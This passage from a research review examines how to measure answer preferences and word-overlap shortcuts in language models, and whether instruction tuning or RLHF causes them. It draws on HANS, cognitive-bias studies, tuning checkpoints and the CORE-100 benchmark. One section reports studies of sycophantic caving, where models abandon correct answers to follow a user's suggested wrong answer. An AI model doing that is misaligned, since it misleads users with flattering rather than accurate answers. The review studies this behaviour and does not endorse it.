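The sum runs over all the labels. Reif and Schwartz average the probabilities within each gold label and then average those results, so an uneven mix of gold labels does not distort the score. With two labels, BiasScore is the distance between 0.5 and the average probability of "yes". If a model always gives its answer a probability of 1, BiasScore equals |D|/2.

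Most models are less certain than that, so the two measures can disagree. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every item has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but it always answers "yes", so its RSD is 1. A model can also be equally accurate on both labels for easy items and still give "yes" too much probability, which may lead to an accuracy gap on harder items. Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both measures, and found that instruction tuning often moved them in opposite directions.

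RSD and BiasScore describe how a model's answers or probabilities favor some answers over others on a particular set of items. If all of those items have the cue, a shortcut also raises both measures. They measure the general preference only when the tester computes them on the control set.

### Changing the answer words or removing the content

A model may be biased toward the word "yes" rather than toward the judgement "entailment". A tester can check this by reversing what "yes" means. For example, "yes" means entailment in answer to "Must the second sentence be true if the first is true?" but non-entailment in answer to "Could the second sentence be false if the first is true?"

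Suppose D is 26 points with the first prompt and 10 with the second, and entailment is the favoured label in both. The model then leans towards entailment by (26 + 10)/2 = 18 points and towards the word "yes" by (26 − 10)/2 = 8 points, assuming it understands both questions equally well. The 18 points could come from the cue or from a general preference for judging that one sentence entails another, so the control set is still needed.

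The reversed question needs careful wording. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on whether one statement follows from another, and negated the question in two ways. Questions such as "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" had the same intended answer, but average accuracy was 52.3% with the first and 33.6% with the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. People often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, so a model may reasonably answer "yes" to mean that the statement is correct. A tester who used the second wording could mistake that reading for a strong preference for "yes".

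Another check is to remove the input's content and see which answer the model favors. Reif and Schwartz describe calibration methods that estimate this preference by replacing the input with "N/A", an empty string or a placeholder for a hidden word. Another version uses random words from the task's texts and averages over 20 such inputs. On these inputs, a model without a preference should give each label about the same probability.

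The usual placeholders are a poor choice for the overlap cue. If the premise and the hypothesis are both "N/A", they overlap completely, and "entailment" is arguably the right answer. An empty hypothesis also contains no word that the premise lacks. Using different random words for the two sentences avoids this problem. A tester could also build the hypothesis by reordering the premise's random words. If the model gave "entailment" a higher probability with the reordered words than with different words, that would suggest an effect of overlap.

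A model's answers to content-free inputs only roughly indicate how it treats real ones. In Reif and Schwartz's experiments, corrections based on the fixed placeholders improved accuracy little or not at all, and they substantially worsened the bias of instruction-tuned models. Corrections based on random words from the task did better. A control set of real sentences is therefore the better measure, and content-free inputs can serve as a quick additional check.

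### Which way models lean

If RLHF taught models to agree, they should lean towards "yes", but recent studies do not show a consistent lean in that direction.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts, including some NLI questions, worded in several forms. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". A yes/no prompt asked about the first option, as in "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five models rejected the first option more often in the yes/no form. GPT-4o chose the second option for 37% of the questions in the neutral form and answered "no" to 63% in the yes/no form. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

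The results for "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" cast doubt on Braun's conclusion that the models prefer the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. Answering "no" to this question means that the clause is valid, so a preference for the word should have made models choose "valid" more often than in the neutral form. All five models chose it less often. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times in the neutral form and 1,476 times in the "disagree" form.

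A tendency to reject whatever option the question proposes would fit all of these results better. The neutral prompt always listed the same option first, and may also have favoured it for that reason. If so, some of the shift towards "no" would be the loss of that advantage.

Hasan and colleagues measured bias in 29 models as accuracy on items where "yes" was right minus accuracy on items where "no" was right, which is D with "yes" as the favoured label. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The bias ranged from +84 points for Qwen3 0.6B to −66 for Gemma 4 E2B.

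They also took the lower of the two accuracies as a "competence floor". Only nine models had a floor above 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, and seven of those leaned towards "no", some only slightly. If capable models also lean towards "no" in an NLI test, this preference will reduce D and may hide a shortcut.

The lean also depends on how the question is worded. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards "no" by 25 points overall. On ordinary questions, such as "Is it true that...?", it was 2 points more accurate when "yes" was right. The overall lean came from negated questions, on which the model was 51 points more accurate when "no" was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards "yes" by 10 points overall, but by 35 on ordinary questions.

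Those 35 points could have causes other than a preference for one answer. On ordinary questions, the right answer was "yes" for valid inferences and "no" for invalid ones, and the invalid ones may have been harder. Many invalid inferences also had high word overlap between premise and conclusion, so a model that relied on overlap would tend to answer "yes". For example, one question asked whether "Savir might be at the party" makes it probable that Savir will be at the party. Negating the questions reverses the right answers, so averaging over both forms keeps differences between valid and invalid inferences from being mistaken for a preference for the word "yes".

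An answer preference measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, so the control set should use exactly the same question and reasoning settings as the cue set. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever the model allowed it and otherwise kept it low, so their figures may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

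## Testing whether tuning caused the gap

Sun and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning or RLHF gave the models their shortcuts. Their argument has four steps:

1. Three tuned models were less accurate on non-entailment than on entailment items in HANS.
2. Their base counterparts showed little or no decline.
3. The decline also appeared zero-shot, so the in-context examples did not create it.
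4. Tuning is what separates the tuned models from the base models, so tuning caused the decline.

The tuned models' accuracy does decline between labels, but tuning could have caused this by making the models answer "yes" more often, without changing how they respond to overlap. A causal test has to show that tuning changed that response, and the 2024 comparison with base models is too weak to do so.

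### What the base models' scores can show

D can detect a shortcut in a base model only if the model is doing the task. A model that guesses at random has a D of zero, even if it would strongly link overlap to entailment once it could do the task.

With 16 examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B was close to guessing. It got 57% of the items right, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3. Alpaca, its tuned version, had a d′ of about zero on the same test, so tuning had not made it any better at telling the labels apart. The criterion moved from about zero to −0.53, because LLaMA answered "entailment" half the time and Alpaca 70% of the time. Either a new preference for "yes" or a new shortcut would produce this result.

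GPT-3 davinci did better, at 63%, but its D was not published and may have been strongly negative. A general lean towards "non-entailment" could have hidden an effect of overlap. Davinci and ChatGPT are also not a matched pair. Sun and colleagues chose pairs with comparable numbers of parameters, but OpenAI has not published all the differences between the two models. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the same warning about davinci and text-davinci-002, an earlier tuned model from OpenAI.

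The T5 pair is the best evidence for the 2024 claim. T5 and Flan-T5 had similar zero-shot accuracies, 69.5% and 72.6%, but only Flan-T5 showed a decline (55 points). However, T5 may not be a true base model, because the text-format tasks in its pretraining, which made the zero-shot test possible, may have included labelled NLI data. If they did, the comparison is between two models with different amounts of supervised training. It would also be unclear why T5 learned NLI from labelled data without showing the decline that one-sided data should produce.

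T5's results also depended heavily on the prompt, since its accuracy fell to 50% when the prompt included 16 examples. Its unpublished zero-shot D could be as low as −61 points, so T5 itself may have strongly favored one label.

The zero-shot declines rule out in-context examples as the only source of the problem, but they do not separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining, because GPT-3 and LLaMA have no zero-shot results to compare with. A tester can get zero-shot answers from base models like these by comparing the probabilities they give to "yes" and "no", but the answers may be guesses. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) used this method with a base model of 530 billion parameters, which had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The model was right 48.6% of the time with no examples, about as often as guessing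 would be, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several.

### How the prompt format can hide a bias

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) shows how misleading a base model's low score can be. Gupta, Zhang and Jin gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as the user's remark "I think the answer is B." They counted how often models caved, meaning that a model that was right without the cue switched to the wrong option when the cue was present.

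They compared six base models with their tuned versions. In chat format, where special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, tuning seemed to increase caving in four of the six pairs. But four of the base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few right answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four pairs where it had appeared.

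On questions that both versions answered correctly in plain text, tuning significantly reduced caving in four models. It raised caving in OLMo-2 from 33% to 43%, though the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the generated text instead of the probabilities of the option letters. A tester who had used only the chat format would have attributed the caving to tuning, even though most of the base models already caved.

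These results show that finding no bias in a base model means little until the tester has checked that the model can do the task in that format. They do not show that LLaMA or GPT-3 had a hidden overlap shortcut, because a user's suggestion is a different cue from word overlap.

### Biases that appear after tuning

Some evidence does support a role for tuning. *Instructed to Bias* compared base and tuned models on biases known from human psychology. One is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth more on average. Another is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people tend to accept the argument "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent things; therefore some diamonds are transparent" because the conclusion sounds true, although it does not follow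 from the premises.

Belief bias resembles the problem in HANS. The task is to decide whether a conclusion follows, and a believable conclusion is a cue to answer "valid". Itzhak and colleagues also used a control set that replaced the real nouns with made-up words such as "zint" and "thade". Their bias score is the share of answers that match the bias on the test items minus the same share on the control items. In the table, "valid" compares valid arguments that have believable conclusions to valid arguments that use made-up words, and "invalid" compares invalid arguments that have unbelievable conclusions to invalid arguments that use made-up words.

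| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid | Belief bias, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | Base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5-XXL | Base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
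| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score was higher in the tuned models, although two of the differences from the base model (davinci-002 on valid arguments and Flan-T5 on the certainty effect) were not statistically significant. The scores also rose from davinci-002 to davinci-003, which fits the idea that RLHF strengthens the biases. Results for a third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. Flan-T5 scored 0.20 on one version of the test and −0.18 on the other.

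The comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the 2024 comparison. The researchers took the base models' answers from the probabilities of a fixed set of options, and the tuned models' answers from generated text. In the decoy test, davinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were, so its score does not measure how it compared them. When Mistral's base model was given a few examples of the answer format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's zero-shot score, so in that case the bias appeared without tuning. The other base scores stayed low even with examples, so format alone does not explain the differences in the table. The study does not establish whether the biases began in pretraining.

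Tuning does not make answers more uneven in general. Reif and Schwartz tested models on 279 tasks with at most two examples in the prompt. Base models had an RSD (the relative spread of per-label accuracy) of around 0.9, which fell sharply after instruction tuning. Part of that fall comes from higher overall accuracy, which lowers RSD even if D stays the same.

BiasScore, which measures how far the average probabilities are from an even split, often rose after tuning. The tuned models had become more confident on some labels than on others. The RSD results for the Llama 2 chat models may also look too good, because their tuning data included the Flan collection, and about a fifth of that collection comes from the benchmark that supplied the test tasks.

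These results describe answer preferences over whole tasks and don't isolate any cue, so a tuned model could have more even accuracy across labels on most tasks and still rely on overlap more than its base model did. But the results make it hard to argue that tuning normally widens the gap between labels.

### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing a model before and after tuning shows when a bias appears, but not necessarily where it comes from. To find the source, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the tuning data of two models. OLMo-7B is normally tuned on Tulu-2, a set of dialogues, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on each dataset, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases in every resulting model.

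The models' biases grouped mainly by base model. If the tuning data had determined the biases, models tuned on Flan would have resembled each other whichever base model they started from. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely, was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by tuning data. Both scores are low, so even the grouping by base model was loose. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of dialogues.

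The scores from before and after the original tuning show why a simple comparison can mislead.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Both base models scored close to zero on belief bias with valid arguments, and tuning moved them in opposite directions. The difference became visible only after tuning, but its direction depended mostly on the base model. When each model was tuned on the other's dataset, most OLMo models still had negative scores on this form of belief bias and on the certainty effect, and most T5 models still had positive ones.

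This result concerns cognitive biases and may not carry over to overlap cues. The overlap cue depends on labelled sentence pairs, which are common in some tuning datasets and rare in others, so the choice of tuning data could matter much more for it. OLMo and T5 also differ in both architecture and pretraining data. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models' average bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

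Pretraining could also affect how well a model uses word order. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* found that models whose pretraining data included code generalised better when learning syntax-dependent tasks from examples in the prompt.

### How tuning can bring out an existing habit

Gupta and colleagues looked for the source of caving in the models' attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. In three of the five models they examined, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Copying the base model's weights for the main heads into the tuned model barely changed how often it caved, so the difference between the two models was not in those weights.

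They then trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant dialogues without cues. In chat format, it now followed the cue at least as often as a model trained on the full set of 939,000 examples. Even without any tuning, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the share of cued answers from 22% to 69% on items where a tuned model had followed the cue. Tuning the model to behave as an assistant was therefore enough to produce the bias, even without examples of it in the data.

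*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. The heads that carry a user's stated opinion already existed in the base model, and the ten strongest in the tuned model had more than twice as much effect after tuning as before. Choosing the heads by their strength in the tuned model probably exaggerates that ratio.

Later stages of tuning can also increase a model's reliance on a cue. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on checkable answers. The cue had a stronger effect after this stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. This method differs from RLHF, though both use reinforcement learning.

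If overlap works like this, the 2024 claim would be partly right. Tuning would cause the decline on HANS by bringing out a link between overlap and entailment that the model learned in pretraining. Balancing the labels in the tuning data might then do little to prevent the decline.

### When tuning repairs a judgment

Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their tuned versions, using the same plain prompt for both and reading the answers from their probabilities. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI.

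Tuning lowered the models' sensitivity on average, with a mean change in d′ of −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11) and a fall in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. The result varied with the prompt. Across three wordings, the mean change was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 combinations.

Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could separate human from AI texts well both before and after tuning, so the models had not lost the information. But several tuned models had a d′ below zero, meaning they gave "AI" a higher probability for human texts than for AI texts. A preference for one answer cannot produce this, because it affects both kinds of text equally. On the chat messages, most tuned models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages were less formal than the human ones.

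Tuning had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which the models had to judge true or false. The highest d′ the test could measure was 4.54.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
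| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |

Four base models did badly and improved greatly with tuning, although the two Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on the answer words, so their scores are uncertain. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model. In OLMo 2 and Apertus before tuning, a classifier trained on simple statements gave the wrong answer on negated ones, as if it detected whether the city and country matched and ignored the "not". If the models' answers depended on the same signal, which Laubrock did not test item by item, the base models had a shortcut that tuning removed.

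A third task gives more direct evidence of a shortcut in base models. When they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, they rated positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones. Whether a review was positive explained 41% to 90% of the variation in their judgments, even though equal shares of the genuine and fake reviews were positive. Tuning largely removed this shortcut, reducing the figure to between 2% and 32%, except in OLMo 3 Think, where it was still 76%. But the tuned models were not much better at spotting fake reviews, and they now had a strong bias toward answering "truthful", which they did 83% to 92% of the time.

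### Which stage changed the answers

The developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus released checkpoints, saved copies of the model, from each stage of tuning, so Laubrock could see at which stage the answers changed. Supervised fine-tuning is the stage that trains a model to imitate example answers. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after this stage and stayed near that level afterward. Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed close to zero. The improvement on negated statements also came at this stage in both models.

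OLMo 3 mostly fitted the same pattern. There were two exceptions on the authorship task, where one version of OLMo 3 got worse on chat messages only during preference training and Apertus showed no clear change on newspaper passages at any stage. The timing broadly supports the idea that labelled examples matter more than human preferences, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the task.

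Laubrock then tested the role of the data directly. He trained several versions of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, with three runs for each version. For some versions, he added about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles, with either correct or random labels.

| Added judgments | New articles like those in training | Newspaper passages | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
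|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |

Tuning on correct labels greatly improved d′ on news and textbooks but pushed it below zero on chat messages. The features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in the chats, and the tuned models applied what they had learned to both. This is shortcut behavior, and the tuning data clearly taught it. The version tuned on random labels is an important comparison because it learned the question and the answer words but no useful link between text and label.

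However, the experiment did not explain the original decline. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone kept the answers close to the base model's, while OLMo 2's official fine-tuning had lowered d′ to about −0.5 on newspaper passages and textbook summaries. Either the full set of about 940,000 conversations contains something the sample lacked, or the official method, which adjusts every parameter, has a stronger effect.

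### A test that would settle the cause

Nobody has yet run this kind of experiment on word overlap. The cheapest first step is to give cue and control sets to the released checkpoints of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Apertus and Tülu 3. At each stage, the tester would calculate the effect of the cue from the two declines. The contribution of a stage is then

change in cue effect = cue effect after the stage − cue effect before it.

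The tester should give all checkpoints the same plain prompt and read the answers from the probabilities of the answer words. Tuned models also need a test in chat format, because that is how people use them. The results should include the share of probability on the answer words, since Laubrock excluded conditions where it was below 30%, and d′ on the control set. If a base model's d′ there is close to zero, a small cue effect is not evidence that it lacks the shortcut.

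This would show at which stage the cue effect changes but not what in the training changed it. For that, the tester has to tune copies of one base model on different data:

- **Skewed data:** an ordinary instruction mixture in which high overlap usually goes with entailment.
- **Balanced data:** the same mixture, with equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments among the high-overlap pairs.
- **No sentence pairs:** the same mixture without NLI, paraphrase and similar tasks.
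- **Random labels:** the skewed mixture with the NLI labels shuffled, so the model learns the format of the task but no link to overlap.
- **Plain text:** the same amount of further training on ordinary text, without instructions.

The plain-text version shows whether further training of any kind would have the same effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used a similar comparison for another fault, failing to pick options at the frequencies specified in a prompt. Instruction tuning made this fault much worse, but further training on other material did not.

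Balancing the labels among MNLI's full-overlap examples would take only 1,897 new non-entailments, about as many examples as Laubrock added to change the authorship judgments. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) already added counterexamples to MNLI to weaken the overlap rule in an earlier generation of models.

The different explanations predict different results.

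| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The base model has a large cue effect, and tuning does not increase it | Pretraining produced the shortcut |
| The cue effect grows with skewed data but not with balanced data | The labels in the tuning data taught the shortcut |
| The cue effect grows equally in every instruction-tuned version, including the one without sentence pairs | Tuning brought out a link from pretraining |
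| D grows equally on the cue and control sets | Tuning created a general preference for one answer |

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Across the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained, accuracy on the non-entailment items of HANS's word-overlap subset ranged from 5% to 55%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 points. If larger models vary as much, the difference in D between two versions would have a margin of error of at least ±16 points with three runs each. Ten runs each would reduce it to about ±9. Three seeds, the number used in both the cross-tuning study and Laubrock's training experiment, would be enough to detect a gap as large as Flan-T5's but not one as small as ChatGPT's lower result of 16 points.

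To test the claim about RLHF, the tester would further train the balanced version, whose labels give no reason to link overlap with entailment, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. If the cue effect then grew, the preference stage would be the cause. The public OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints cannot replace this step, because their developers used direct preference optimisation and rewards for checkable answers instead.

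## What per-label results show for later models

The fullest set of HANS scores by label for chat models comes from Shortcut Suite (Yuan and colleagues, October 2024), which tests for six kinds of cue. Newer models have since replaced all eight that it covered, but the scores are still useful because Shortcut Suite ran the same test on each model with several prompts. The table gives D, calculated from the accuracies for each label, first with no examples in the prompt and then with three examples from MNLI.

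| Model | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −3 → −3 | 22 → 20 | 17 → 2 |
| Gemini-Pro | −16 → 2 | 40 → 57 | 31 → 65 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −14 → 55 | 0 → 68 | 27 → 87 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 37 → −9 | 26 → −6 | 35 → 23 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 57 → 49 | 94 → 75 | 95 → 80 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 26 → 96 | 8 → 97 | 43 → 98 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 34 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 65 → 100 |
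| Mistral-7B | −42 → 0 | −16 → 16 | −27 → 24 |

Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-13B came closest to relying on word matching alone. On the subsequence items, it scored 99.7% on entailment and 6.0% on non-entailment. GPT-4 scored 95.8% and 73.5% on the same items, although it made almost no mistakes on the word-overlap items. Mistral-7B's negative accuracy declines without examples fit its tendency to answer "neutral".

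Adding three examples to the prompt could reverse the sign of D in either direction. On the word-overlap items, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 69.5% on entailment and 83.8% on non-entailment to 93.3% and 38.7%. LLaMA2-Chat-7B moved the other way, with D falling from 37 points to −9. On the subsequence items, LLaMA2-Chat-70B had the smallest decline of the three LLaMA2 models without examples and the largest with them. The sign and size of D depend on both the model and the prompt, so even the ranking of models by D may change with the prompt.

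The suite's ordinary MNLI sample can serve as a rough control set, as MNLI did for BERT. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 54.3% on it with no examples in the prompt. If every mistake was a wrong "entailment", the model gave that answer to 69% of the neutral and contradiction pairs, so 69% is the most it could have been. A fixed preference for "entailment" could therefore explain why the model wrongly accepted 58% of the word-overlap non-entailments on HANS, but not why it accepted 94% of the subsequence ones and 99% of the constituent ones.

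A higher overall score did not always mean a smaller decline. In an extra zero-shot test, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct scored 74.5% on MNLI and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scored 62.2%, but D on the constituent items was 73 points for the larger model and 39 for the smaller one.

### What is missing for newer models

There appear to be no published HANS or PAWS results by label for chat models released in 2025 or 2026. *UNMASK* (2026) breaks down HANS results, but only for BERT and RoBERTa, two similar older models, after training on NLI data. Yuan and colleagues gave only overall accuracy for PAWS, which was 64.2% for GPT-4.

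The most recent HANS score for a chat model seems to be for GPT-4o, released in 2024. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports zero-shot accuracy of 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. It does not split the HANS score by label, so D could be anything from −36 to 36 points.

Changing the prompt can also shift the balance of answers. When the same researchers added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning, GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" 1,759 more times over the 30,000 HANS items, so D, which equals 2*p* − 1, fell by about 12 points. Accuracy rose to 87%, but the researchers concluded that the diagrams had exaggerated small differences between the sentences and had not helped the model to understand them.

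*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) uses a test similar in design to HANS. Each hypothesis repeats the premise and changes only the form of the verb. "The boy was running in the park" entails "The boy ran in the park", but "The carpenter was building a gazebo" does not entail "The carpenter built a gazebo", because the carpenter may not have finished. Ma and Miyao wrote 100 items of each kind and told the models to reason strictly from the text.

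Of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, six were 94 to 100 points less accurate on the non-entailments than on the entailments. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 98% on the entailments and 2% on the non-entailments. The seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a decline of 50 points. In nearly all the mistakes on non-entailments, the models answered "true".

Word overlap is only one possible cause. Ma and Miyao think the models treat a started task as likely to be finished, because stories tend to mention a goal when someone reaches it. They also tested premises in which the work is interrupted, for example by a storm that destroys the half-built gazebo. The overlap stayed the same, but in the six models with the largest declines the share of "true" answers fell from at least 94% to between 46% and 75%. A model that only matched words would not have changed its answers. The test has no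 items with low overlap, so it can't show how much overlap contributed. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so these declines are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

### Where reasoning models are near the ceiling

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have nearly solved some tests of logical inference. Roy, M and colleagues (*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, 2025) gave models a list of facts and rules and asked whether a statement followed, which took up to 11 steps of deduction. One version used ordinary words ("Batman is kind"), and another replaced some of those words with random characters so that models could not rely on familiar word associations.

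GPT-5 scored 100% both with the original words and with random characters in their place, so its accuracy could not differ between labels. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 93% to 65% when random characters replaced the words. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 64% and 65%. Several smaller models mostly repeated one label, so their overall accuracy reflected a preference for that label more than skill at deduction.

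*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2026) tested belief bias with Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions are valid but hard to believe. GPT-5-mini scored 99.7%, Qwen3-32B about 99%, and GPT-4o about 80%. A model that judged arguments by how believable they sound would fail these items, so the top scores rule out heavy reliance on that cue. But every argument in the set is valid, so a model that always answered "valid" would score 100%. A matching set of invalid arguments would show whether the high scores partly reflect a tendency to answer "valid".

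Models that reason before answering still have some weaknesses of this kind. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. The reasoning models generally did better, but their accuracy still fell as the sentences became more complex.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. When the company Opper AI tried the question on 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials. The short distance is a cue for walking, but the correct answer is to drive because the car has to be at the car wash, which the question doesn't state.

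Testers usually score such questions by counting how often a model accounts for the hidden constraint. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a model that always recommends driving also answers "drive". A tester can tell the two apart by asking about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Only the model that accounts for the constraint will change its answer to "walk".

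Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of this kind. A small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the answer to both versions. The models answered each question seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

This is the two-sided logic of HANS. The cue is present in both versions, so it can't predict the answer. The favoured label is the action the cue suggests, which is correct when the constraint is absent. D is therefore accuracy without the constraint minus accuracy with it, and a model that always followed the cue would have a D of 100 points. The table gives the results, and D is calculated from the published scores.

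| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint absent | Average | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 93.8% | −11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 92.1% | −9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 91.3% | −16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 90.8% | −18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 81% | 89.7% | −18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 77% | 85.7% | −17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 75% | 82.6% | −15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 76% | 81.9% | −11 |
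| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 80.5% | −22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 70.5% | −20 |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93.3% | −6 |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a present one, with false application rates from 12% to 39%. Li and colleagues' main score, selectivity, is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies minus the rate when it doesn't. This equals twice the average accuracy across the two labels, minus 1, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

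Accuracy on the constrained questions alone equals the average minus D/2. D is negative here, so this score is 4 to 11 points higher than the average. Ranking by this score instead of the average moves Claude Opus 4.6 from fourth to first, DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the human raters, and only slightly. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because their ratings also decided which pairs went into the benchmark.

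### Why the gap runs the other way

A shortcut based on the cue should make D positive. The simplest explanation for the negative values is a general tendency to choose the cautious option, which outweighs the effect of the cue. D combines both effects, so a negative D doesn't show that the cue has no effect.

Li and colleagues also wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the cue for each of 19 scenarios, keeping the constraint in force. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium cue and 84% with the weak cue, so the cue was still drawing models towards the wrong answer.

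They also measured how seven open models' preference for walking changed as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. On the car-wash question, this preference fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, although distance should have made no difference if the models had understood that the car must be at the car wash. The need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving, and in six models the shift was too small to change the answer at short range. GPT-OSS-120B did answer "drive", but that correct answer alone would not have shown that the main reason was its weak preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away.

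The original failure also persists within CORE-100. The ten models averaged 73% accuracy on questions whose constraint, like the car wash's, requires an object to be at the destination, and at least 92% on every other type of constraint. They falsely applied constraints at similar rates for all types, from 19% to 28%. Average D was therefore between about −1 and 8 points for the car-wash type and −11 or lower for the rest, a difference that the overall D does not show. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in only 47% of its answers to constrained questions of the car-wash type.

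These results are for the models as of July 2026, with their default reasoning settings, and developers have since released stronger models. The results also concern everyday advice, so they don't show how the same models would handle word overlap.

### Scoring a model by its weaker answer

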